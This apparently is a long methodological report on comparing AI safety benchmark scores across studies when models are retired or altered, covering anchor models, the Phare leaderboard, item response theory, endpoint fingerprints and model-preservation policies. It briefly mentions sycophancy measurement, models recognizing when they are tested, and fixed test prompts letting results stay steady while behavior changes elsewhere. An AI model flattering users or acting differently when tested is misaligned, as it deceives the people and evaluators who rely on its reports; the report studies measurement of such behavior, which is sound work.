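If the two wordings had come from separate studies, with GPT-4.1 as the only anchor, a reader would subtract 1.3 points from every score in the later study. The reader would then conclude that DeepSeek V3's harmful rate had risen from 15.3% to 32%, although its replies were identical. With DeepSeek V3 as the anchor, the reader would subtract 18 points, which would give GPT-4.1 a harmful rate of about −13%.

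Working with odds instead of percentage points avoids impossible rates, such as those above 100%, and often makes shifts more even across models. It helps only partly here, because the odds roughly tripled for four of the models but rose much less for MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1.

Requests for copyrighted text probably explain much of the unevenness. They make up a quarter of all requests, and their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 wordings, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other category. Judges can reasonably disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a song or novel is harmful, so a model that often writes such paraphrases has more replies whose label can change. Two studies with different judges might agree much better on the other 300 requests.

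In Zhang's experiment, changing the wording affected rankings less than scores. The average rank correlation between wordings was 0.89, where 1 means an identical order, and DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model with every wording. The order was less stable for models with similar scores. When Zhang resampled the requests, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the wording in 84% of the samples. Zhang could not say which wording was most accurate, because nobody had labeled the replies by hand.

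Anchors can also hide a study effect when their scores move in opposite directions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models directly and through "map-reduce" software, which splits a question among several calls to the model and merges the answers. On the same questions from a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the software lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A researcher with only these two anchors would find an average increase of one point and might conclude that the software made no difference.

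A comparison should therefore show each anchor's shift as well as the average. If several different anchors shift by about the same amount, the additive model is a reasonable approximation for AI models like them. If the shifts differ, readers can still compare the anchors but have no sound way to adjust the other models' scores.

Uneven shifts also arise when models face different tasks. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) ranks models for clinical use, but medical specialties chose the models relevant to their own work, and some models faced complex cases more often. According to the paper, changes in rank partly reflect this mix of tasks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated contests among four models in which, halfway through, the kind of task changed and one model dropped out. The final ranking differed completely from the one in which all four stayed, even though each model's chance of winning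 at each task was the same in both versions. The simulation used win rates invented to make the problem visible, so it shows that such distortion is possible but not how common it is.

### Two editions of a safety leaderboard

Giskard, an AI testing company, changed the panel of models in its safety benchmark, Phare, between two editions in 2025. Phare covers hallucination (stating false information as fact), social bias and harmful content in several languages (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, *Phare*, 2025). Giskard published preliminary scores on 31 March (*Phare LLM Benchmark*, 2025). By the 1 July edition, it had also changed how it scored bias. The July panel of 17 models included Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had not released in March.

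The top four models from March all appear in the July edition and can serve as anchors. Each overall score is the average of three module scores. One module's scores are identical in both editions, probably because Giskard reused its earlier results, and another module's scores changed by at most 1.3 points. The third module, presumably bias, has the large changes.

| Model | Overall score, March → July | Shift | Bias score, March → July | Rank, March → July |
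|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.3 → 92.3 | +5.0 | 78.0 → 93.7 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82.7 → 83.2 | +0.5 | 65.8 → 68.0 | 2 → 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6 → 86.4 | +8.8 | 70.7 → 95.9 | 3 → 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.6 → 80.3 | +4.6 | 40.4 → 53.7 | 4 → 11 |

Higher scores are better on Phare, so all four models seem to have improved, even though three of them dropped in rank. Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped for at least two reasons. Llama 3.1 405B overtook it because of the new scoring method, and Llama 4 Maverick was added to the panel and ranked above it.

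Maverick scored 87.8 in July, and where it would have ranked in March depends on the anchor model. Subtracting Haiku's shift of 0.5 points gives 87.3, which narrowly puts Maverick first, while subtracting Llama 3.1 405B's shift of 8.8 points gives 79.0, which puts it third. The average shift of the four anchors, 4.7 points, doesn't show this disagreement.

A more reliable comparison leaves out the bias module, though it then no longer covers bias. Maverick's July average on the other two modules is 85.2, below Gemini 1.5 Pro and both Claude models but above Llama 3.1 405B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranks 11th overall, would rank first among all 17 models on this average.

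In this case, the scoring method mattered more than losing a single model would have. The 17 models in the July edition average 81.0, and removing the top scorer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, lowers the average only to 80.3. The average in the invented study A was much more sensitive to removing a model because the study had four models with very different scores.

Some of the anchor models had been withdrawn by the time of the next major edition, *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025). It reported in December that the newest flagship models were no better at avoiding hallucination than models from 18 months earlier. For example, it compared Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Giskard presumably used results obtained before the older models were withdrawn. The comparison is sound if the prompts and judges stayed the same, and Berenstein says that V2 kept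 the original methodology. However, V2 added reasoning models and a module on jailbreaks, so its overall averages are not comparable with those from July.

Sometimes the tests and the models change at the same time. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) updated a tool that tests how models behave in long simulated conversations. It added 70 scenarios, made the tests harder for models to recognize as tests, and reported results for newer models. If a new model scores better than an older one did in the previous edition, any of these changes could be the reason. Running both models on the same edition would show whether the difference comes from the models or the tests, as long as the older model is still available.

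Some benchmarks have anchors built into their scale. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades systems from "Poor" to "Excellent" relative to a reference that combines the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Using open-weight models is sensible because they stay available. But MLCommons describes the reference as models "available today", which suggests that it may change as better small models appear. A system could then get a lower grade in a later edition without having become less safe. Also grading the old reference models in the new edition would show how far the scale had moved.

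*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no broad safety protocol that evaluators applied consistently to the leading models. It avoided comparing numbers from different papers when the protocols measured different things. It recommends testing fixed panels of model versions repeatedly over time, although retirements would soon leave gaps in a panel of private models.

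### Bounds for models nobody tested

Anchors can correct for a change of judge, but they cannot supply scores for models that a study failed to test. A researcher can still calculate how much those models could matter. Suppose a study plans to test 20 models and gets results for 16, with an average unsafe-response rate of 10%. If the four missing models have an average rate of x%, the average for all 20 is

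(16 × 10 + 4x) / 20 = 8 + 0.2x.

Since x must be between 0 and 100, the full average is between 8% and 28%. The range is 20 points wide because a fifth of the panel is missing, and sending more prompts to the other 16 models would not narrow it.

If an earlier study tested all 20 planned models and found an average of 18%, the average could have risen or fallen within these bounds. A reader may be willing to assume that none of the missing models would exceed 40%, which lowers the upper limit to 16%. The average must then have fallen, provided the two studies used comparable methods. This conclusion depends on the 40% assumption, so a paper should state that assumption openly.

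The median is less sensitive to missing models. With 20 models ranked from safest to least safe, it is halfway between the 10th and 11th scores. If all four missing models were safer than the rest, the median would be halfway between the 6th and 7th of the 16 known scores, and if all four were less safe, between the 10th and 11th. So a few extreme models can move the median only within the middle of the known results. But the median can also fail to reflect a very unsafe model, which may be the one that matters most.

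### Why missing models may be unusually safe or unsafe

Reporting the average of the 16 tested models as the average for all 20 assumes that the missing four are similar. But models can drop out for reasons related to safety.

The most obvious way retirement could affect safety scores is through model age, because it mostly removes older models. Berenstein reports that newer models in Phare were somewhat better at refusing to produce harmful content. If this holds generally, a study that can test only current models will find a lower rate of harmful replies than one that also includes their predecessors. Some of those predecessors may still be in use as downloaded copies. Berenstein found little difference in hallucination between generations, so losing the older models would affect hallucination scores less.

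If a study loses small models, the direction of the bias again depends on the test. In Phare, larger models were less likely to produce harmful content, but size was not clearly related to jailbreak resistance. Less capable models did better when the attacker encoded the request, probably because they could not decode it. A panel without small models could therefore look too safe on plain requests and slightly too vulnerable to encoded ones.

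Losing one developer's models can affect a comparison of safety scores more than losing a random selection. Every Anthropic model in Phare V2 resisted more than 75% of jailbreaks, while every Google model except Gemini 3 Pro resisted fewer than 50%. Losses were also uneven in Chatbot Arena, where *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones had dropped out or become inactive.

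A developer may restrict access to a model because it is dangerous, for example because it is unusually good at hacking. An independent study of hacking risks would then lack the most relevant model, and its average could understate what the most capable systems can do.

### Item response theory

A study may also have incomplete results for a model, such as replies to only half of the prompts. Comparing raw averages is then misleading if some prompts are harder than others. Exam designers have the same problem when students sit different versions of a test, and they often solve it with item response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a safety test, the models are the students, the prompts are the questions and a safe reply is a correct answer.

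In the two-parameter version, the probability that model i gives a safe reply to prompt j is

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)]).

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and bⱼ is the prompt's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of replying safely. The discrimination aⱼ determines how sharply that chance rises with ability, so a prompt with a high aⱼ is good at separating safer models from less safe ones.

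Two prompts might both have a discrimination of 1 but differ in difficulty, with the easy one at −1 and the hard one at 1. A model with ability 1 replies safely to the easy prompt 88% of the time and to the hard prompt 50% of the time. For a model with ability 0, the rates are 73% and 27%. If a study tests the better model only on prompts like the hard one and the weaker model only on prompts like the easy one, the better model's raw score is 50% and the weaker model's is 73%, so the weaker model looks safer. Item response theory can correct this if other models have answered both kinds of prompt.

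*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models accessed through OpenRouter. The study set the temperature to zero, limited replies to 1,024 tokens and collected one reply per prompt. It kept 5,067 prompts after removing unusable ones, such as those on which every model behaved the same way.

Of the 192 models, 169 had complete responses on all eight benchmarks. The other 23, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were missing from at least one. The paper does not give a reason, so the 23 cannot be used to estimate how often models are unavailable. Another 35 models lacked a valid score from the judge for at least one prompt, which left 134 for the analysis of what the benchmarks have in common. The 192 also include the classifier Llama Guard 4, but one unsuitable model is unlikely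 to have affected the overall results much.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately on every benchmark and found that three underlying factors explained 77% of the variance in those estimates.

| Factor | Benchmarks | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | The model refuses harmful requests, but also more harmless ones |
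| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | The model avoids false claims and does well on Do-Not-Answer's harmful requests |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | The model does well on both benchmarks, one of general harm and one of health-related harm |

One factor explained only 47% of the variance, while two explained 69%. Two factors also scored better than three on one of the statistical criteria, so the safest conclusion is that the benchmarks measure at least two different things. The factor names are the researchers' own summaries and may not fit every benchmark. Do-Not-Answer, for example, tests whether models refuse harmful requests, yet it grouped with TruthfulQA.

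These results limit which studies can be compared. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so a model that does well on one usually does well on the other. Both correlated strongly and negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. If study A uses HarmBench and study B uses OR-Bench-Hard, a model can seem safe in one and poor in the other even if its behavior is the same. Researchers then cannot use anchors to estimate a single study effect and subtract it. For AI agents, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared twelve models on four benchmarks and also found that the choice of benchmark changed how the models ranked.

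The method can also shorten the testing of anchors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose 25 prompts for each factor and used them to estimate the full scores of models that had not been used to choose the prompts. The typical error for refusal strictness was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five points, compared with about six for 25 random prompts. A group could run such a short test on a dozen models during a 60-day notice period. But an error of five points is larger than the three-point judge effect in the invented example, so a full run is better for the few models on which the comparison will depend.

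### Linking scales from different years

Ability has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every model's ability and every prompt's difficulty leaves all the differences θᵢ − bⱼ unchanged, so the predicted replies stay the same. They also stay the same if every ability and difficulty is doubled and every discrimination is halved. Researchers therefore have to choose the zero and the unit themselves.

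Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, which puts zero near the average model in their panel. If the same kind of statistical model is fitted to a later panel of stricter models, zero will represent a stricter model. An ability of 0.5 would then mean different things in the two studies, much as the averages did in studies A and B.

Models tested in both studies can put the scores on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many capability benchmarks, normally sets the scale by fixing the difficulty and slope of one anchor benchmark, WinoGrande. It also tries fixing the abilities of two models instead. Two are needed because one sets the zero and the other sets the unit. In the paper, the estimates varied somewhat with the choice of anchor benchmark, and the results were sensitive to which benchmarks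 were included.

Shared prompts can also make scores comparable, even if every model in the earlier study has been retired. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) groups models by the half-year of their release and keeps each item's difficulty fixed from one group to the next. This works if the items' relative difficulty is the same for new and old models. For safety tests, that assumption may fail if developers have trained newer models on published prompts. Changes in technology can also make predictions less accurate. In the same paper, judge models compared transcripts to predict ability, and judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

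Estimates for individual prompts also depend on which models are tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into random halves and picked the 25 prompts that best separated the models in one half. In the other half, the estimated discrimination of those prompts was only 68% as high on AdvBench and 76% as high on HarmBench, even after a statistical correction for small samples. Newer and older models differ by more than chance, so the estimates might carry over less well from year to year than between random halves.

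### Checking that an anchor is still the same model

All these links assume that an anchor is the same model in both studies. If a host compresses P between the studies and P's unsafe rate rises by three points, the change looks the same as the effect of a stricter judge. DeepSeek R1 would have been a misleading anchor for comparing the legibility of reasoning, because its results differed widely between hosts.

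One check is to compare replies prompt by prompt. Two models with the same overall score usually fail on different prompts, so the pattern of safe and unsafe replies can identify a model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-prompt ability test could not distinguish on any benchmark, but half of these pairs differed on more than 1,000 of the about 5,000 prompts in the full set.

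To test the fingerprints, the team collected new replies to 500 prompts from each of 16 endpoints and matched each endpoint to the model whose earlier results agreed with it most. This identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. The team also found two catalogue entries that differed from each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of prompts, slightly less than either differed from itself between runs, so both entries probably led to the same weights.

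This comparison also needs a baseline for ordinary variation. When the team tested endpoints again, a typical endpoint's results changed on 2.8% of prompts in Do-Not-Answer and 25% in TruthfulQA, where the scoring depends on a similarity threshold. A difference on 10% of prompts would therefore be suspicious on Do-Not-Answer but unremarkable on TruthfulQA.

One endpoint's results had changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA prompts after two months. The paper gives a baseline of only 2.0% for this case, compared with a typical 25%, so a real change in behavior is very likely. The fingerprint cannot show whether the weights, the host or something else had changed. Whatever the cause, studies could no longer use this endpoint as an anchor for comparison without correction.

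A fingerprint also requires the first study's result for each prompt. If study A published only that P gave unsafe replies to four of 100 prompts, study B could find four unsafe replies again, but there would be no way to tell whether they came from the same prompts.

### What the statistics cannot recover

Item response theory can place a partly tested model on the common scale, but its estimate for an untested model is only the starting assumption. If that assumption is a standard normal distribution, the estimate is an ability of zero with a standard deviation of one. Every missing model would get this same estimate, however safe it is, so the estimate doesn't narrow the bounds of 8% and 28%.

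Partial results can also mislead. The method treats missing replies as uninformative after accounting for ability and difficulty. If filters or length limits caused the gaps, the missing replies may differ from the rest in ways the estimate does not capture. The formula also assumes that one ability explains a model's replies within a benchmark. A model that refuses every question about weapons but answers most questions about fraud would break that assumption, and its overall ability would describe neither behavior well.

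## What saved outputs, preserved weights and continued access can restore

When a model becomes unavailable, the remedies differ in whether they let researchers rescore old answers, rerun old prompts, or try new ones, such as the same requests in another language.

| Remedy | Score old answers again | Repeat old prompts | Ask new questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved raw outputs | Yes | No | No | They cover only the prompts that someone sent |
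| Pinned snapshot and host | Only with saved outputs | Until retirement | Until retirement | The host can change its software under the same name |
| Open weights on controlled hardware | Only with saved outputs | Yes | Yes | A local copy may behave differently from the original hosted service |
| Weights that a developer stores privately | Only with saved outputs | Not until the developer runs the model again | Not until the developer runs the model again | Outsiders depend on the developer's decision |
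| Research access after retirement | Only with saved outputs | Yes, if the old settings still work | Yes | The developer decides who gets access and for how long |

Saved outputs need little storage. At five kilobytes per record, 2,000 replies from twenty models take up 10 megabytes. No host can withdraw them, and Sarkar could correct and extend a study from 293 saved outputs after half of its ranked models were no longer available. But saved outputs only cover the prompts that were run. If critics suspect that the 80% refusal rate depended on one line in the instructions, testing this requires replies to a version without that line, which only a working model can produce.

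Open weights make this possible for as long as somebody keeps a copy. Developers can update or remove downloadable models too, so Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded a model and to store a copy if they can. Higton and colleagues found that such a copy can give the same labels every time when researchers run it at temperature zero on hardware they control. Researchers still can't use it to find out what a particular host did, such as what went wrong with DeepSeek R1 at Targon.

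### A record of one test call

Sarkar recommends treating the raw outputs of a hosted evaluation as its main result and dating every measurement. Sebastian Baltes and colleagues give similar advice in their *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, and also ask researchers to report session traces, which are records of the exchanges between the researcher and the model.

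The invented record below shows what this could mean for one prompt in the refusal test. The model is real, and Anthropic plans to retire it on 22 January 2027.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Call | Refusal test, prompt 37 of 100, first attempt |
| Date and time | 3 December 2026, 14:05:22 UTC |
| Snapshot requested | claude-opus-4-5-20251101 |
| Model name in the reply | claude-opus-4-5-20251101 |
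| Host and route | Anthropic's API, called directly, no fallback |
| API version | 2023-06-01 |
| Settings | Temperature 0, maximum reply 1,024 tokens, reasoning off, no tools |
| System instruction | None |
| Prompt | "How can I get into my neighbor's house without a key?" |
| Raw response | "I can't help with entering someone else's home…" (complete reply and metadata in a separate file) |
| Reason for stopping | Normal end of reply |
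| Tokens | 19 in, 86 out |
| Error | None (status 200) |
| Judge | Gemma 4 31B, local copy with file hash, instructions version 2, temperature 0 |
| Judge's output | "Refusal", with its full explanation in the same file |

Some of these fields look redundant but help diagnose problems. The two model names differ when an alias has moved. The input token count was the best evidence that an endpoint for Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma. The record of a call through an aggregator also needs the endpoint's full name and precision. A failed call needs the same record, with the complete error message in place of the reply, because a later reader may be able to use it to tell a timeout from a retired model.

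The judge's saved output matters as much as the model's. If the record contains only the label "refusal", nobody can check whether a new judge's label differs because the old one was wrong or because the instructions changed.

Safety researchers have a reason to withhold some model replies, since a successful jailbreak may produce usable instructions for causing harm. They can publish the labels and a hash of each withheld reply, and share the text with other researchers on request. Those researchers can then use the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed since publication.

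Researchers who kept poor records can find a little of the missing information in their API accounts. Anthropic lets customers export their API usage, broken down by key and model. The export can show that a team used Opus 4.5 when its paper identifies the model only as "Claude", but it won't recover the prompts or replies.

### Stored weights and access to Claude Opus 3

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models used heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise does not give anyone outside Anthropic a right to prompt a retired model. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to preserve the transcripts with its own analysis, but a few conversations chosen by the developer cannot replace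 rerunning someone else's test.

Anthropic's public promise to keep models covers only those it has released or used heavily. It may not cover every model behind a published safety score, such as the internal versions that produced some of the figures for Claude Opus 4.7.

Fine-tuned models, which researchers have trained further themselves, are even harder to preserve. OpenAI's customers could fine-tune private models on their own data, but OpenAI disables them when it retires the underlying model. It scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for removal on 23 October 2026. Saving the training data doesn't solve the problem, because OpenAI has also been closing its fine-tuning service. Organizations that had never used the service have been unable to start since May 2026, and active customers cannot train new models from 6 January 2027. A second group could therefore be unable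 to recreate the model even with the original data and code and a generous budget.

Anthropic has kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available as well as storing it. In February 2026, the month after retiring the model, the company announced that it would stay available to all paying chatbot users, and through the API on request. The company intends to grant requests "liberally", according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers found the model's character unusually interesting, and it has not promised the same for other models.

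API access is more useful than chatbot access because it could support a true re-run. A chatbot usually adds its own instructions and offers few settings, so sending old API prompts through it would change the test conditions. Even a test at temperature zero should be possible if approved users can call an API version that accepts the setting. Researchers could easily miss this option, because Anthropic's retirement page doesn't mention it and warns that requests to retired models fail.

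Opus 3 appears to be the only retired model for which a leading developer announced continued research access in 2026. Other programs offer researchers credits rather than continued access to retired models. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes free API credits for approved applicants, and its *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per project. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*, reported that OpenAI would open a 10,000-participant program for academics. Credits could pay for a full set of anchor runs during a model's notice period, but once the model has retired, its standard endpoint returns an error regardless of the account's credit balance.

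Johnson and Obradovich, who had lost access to text-davinci-003, wanted new ways of retiring AI systems that would preserve history and help research. Storing a model privately does something to preserve history, but it doesn't help research until researchers can query the model.

### The withdrawal of Codex

OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex in 2023 shows what can happen when research access is an afterthought. OpenAI released Codex, a family of models for writing code, in August 2021. On 20 March 2023, it announced that it would end support three days later. The email to customers, copied in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, lists four models and recommends GPT-3.5 Turbo instead. OpenAI had always described Codex as a free, limited beta, which may explain the short notice, but Willison (2023) thought such short notice would shake confidence in OpenAI as a platform.

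Researchers had come to depend on this beta. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science preprints with "Codex" in the abstract. The count is rough because it leaves out papers published elsewhere and papers that mention the model only in the main text, while some of the 96 may have discussed Codex without running it. The article refers to "hundreds" of papers that nobody could reproduce any more, but its count doesn't support that figure.

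After the criticism, OpenAI said that researchers could apply to keep using Codex, but it offered access only "for a limited period of time". AI Snake Oil pointed out that the company did not explain who counted as a researcher, how long approval would take or how many people it would accept. An independent group that wanted to check a paper would have needed OpenAI's permission, without knowing when it would expire.

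According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, existing Azure deployments of code-davinci-002, one of the Codex models, could run until 5 July 2024. That was 470 days after OpenAI's own cutoff, but only customers who had set up a deployment by July 2023 could use the extra time. Azure's date had also passed by the time Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce a code-summary study that needed the model.

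AI Snake Oil also predicted that research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would be almost impossible to reproduce, because OpenAI was maintaining snapshots for only three months. This was too pessimistic, since OpenAI kept the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 running until 26 March 2026. However, researchers in 2023 could not have planned around this because OpenAI had not promised to keep the snapshot available that long.

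### Triggers for disclosure and re-testing

Continued access is less useful if the model behind the name has changed without notice. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for when a provider must report such a change or retest the system. Current rules rely on phrases such as "material change" but rarely specify how much a model's behavior must change to qualify. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly covers further training and misses changes such as a new filter or hidden instruction.

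| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on benchmarks or in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | A measurable change across a large set of prompts while the name stays the same | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to hidden instructions, filters, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer, among other parts | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

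The component trigger would help most with reproduction, because it doesn't require anyone to detect a difference in behavior. If a host added a filter in May, a group comparing refusal rates from March and June would know about it. But the group still couldn't test the March version unless the host kept it running.

The other two triggers need thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall leave open how to set them. A threshold that ignores chance would cause many false alarms. In the refusal test, two runs of an unchanged model could differ by five or more refusals as often as four times in ten. With 2,000 prompts, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so a gap of five points would almost never arise by chance.

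Fixed tests also encourage providers to keep results steady on the test prompts while behavior changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use unpublished ones. Rotation makes comparison over time harder because the old version's saved replies don't cover new prompts. The provider would have to run the new prompts on both versions before shutting down the old one.

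Outsiders could check whether providers follow such rules only if the terms of service let them run tests. The legal protection that Abraham and Bucknall propose for benchmarking could require testers to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Giving notice after the test would protect the result better, because a provider that learns of a test in advance could treat the tester's account differently.

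### Requiring open-weight models

A stricter solution is to require researchers to use open-weight models whenever they can. Blankvoort (2026) draws this lesson from Codex in *The benefits of open-source AI*. Michaelov and colleagues agree and would let reviewers reject a paper that relies on closed models unless the researchers justify the choice and limit their conclusions accordingly.

Critics of closed models object that versions change, that parts such as filters are hidden, and that the models usually return only text. With the weights, a researcher can compute the probability that a model will begin its reply with a refusal, instead of estimating it from repeated calls, and can look inside the model for the cause of the refusal.

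Excluding closed models would rule out many of the leading systems. Independent researchers would be left studying models that are easier to reproduce, while only developers tested some of the most capable ones. Michaelov and colleagues reply that researchers shouldn't choose a closed model because of its reported performance, which may not be comparable or stable. This is a fair argument about using a model as a tool, but it is much weaker when people are worried about the closed model itself. Regulators can't use a finding about Llama, however repeatable, to determine how often a closed model helps with dangerous requests.

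Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for several purposes. Researchers who study how AI affects its users should generally test the systems that people actually use. One harmful reply is also enough to prove that a closed model can produce it. Reporting the 80% rate from the refusal test is a broader claim, because readers will expect the rate to hold next month. Michaelov and colleagues consider closed models suitable for such measurements only in principle. This seems too strict for a pinned snapshot with a full record, if the paper presents the rate as a measurement of one service on one date.

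They are also too optimistic in writing that companies offering cheap access to open-weight models resolve the versioning problem. Tests of OpenRouter by Parikh and by Higton's team suggest otherwise. Researchers can avoid the problem by running the weights themselves or using a host that proves which version it is running. Publicly funded services can reduce the expense. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar European project give researchers free access to the internal workings of widely used open models.

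Even with downloaded weights, outsiders need the training data to check whether a model saw the test questions during training. If it did, its score may be misleading. Michaelov and colleagues therefore prefer models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers also released their data and training code. But these models are very different from the systems that most safety evaluations test.

The case for open weights is strongest for judges, the models that score other models' answers. Blankvoort notes that many studies use several closed models as judges, and each of these can become unavailable. Researchers can't replace the model they are studying without changing the question, but they can usually choose the judge. If they choose an open-weight judge that agrees well with human labels, other groups can later use it to score new replies in the same way. Adding one locally run open-weight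 model to a panel of closed judges would also let later studies compare their scores with those of a judge that no company can withdraw.

### Keeping old models available

Michaelov and colleagues would accept more research on closed models if developers let users choose an exact version, kept it available for a reasonable period and gave trustworthy assurances that it had not changed. Many developers already offer dated versions, so the main thing researchers lack is a promise to keep those versions running.

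Cost is the main argument against such a promise. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A rarely used model still occupies expensive hardware between requests. In the discussion of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one commenter doubted this explanation because OpenAI has offered about a hundred models through its API. That shows a company can serve many models at once, but not how much it costs to do so.

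Another commenter, concerned for the models themselves, suggested restarting old models from time to time. One reply was that this would cost nearly as much as running them continuously and bring few of the benefits. For reproduction, though, occasional access would bring most of the benefits, because a second group needs the model for only a few days and can plan ahead. If ten retired models ran in rotation on the same machines for a week each, the developer would pay for roughly one model's hardware instead of ten, plus the work of switching between them, and no group would wait more than nine weeks. The saving could be smaller, because old inference software may be difficult to keep working.

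Continued public access poses a greater security risk for some models than for others. Older models may refuse fewer harmful requests, and people have had longer to find and share ways around their safeguards. Public access would be hard to defend for a model with a known, dangerous weakness that could give an attacker real help. A weak model from 2023 poses much less of a problem, since an attacker can download a more capable one.

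Safety researchers also want to study known weaknesses. They may need the old model to test whether a new defense would have stopped an old attack, or whether a published jailbreak worked as often as reported. Letting researchers apply for access can meet this need without reopening the model to everyone, but the developer then decides who may check claims about its own product. The Codex program had this problem. A developer could reduce it by publishing the selection criteria, a deadline for decisions and an end date, or by letting an outside body choose among the applicants.
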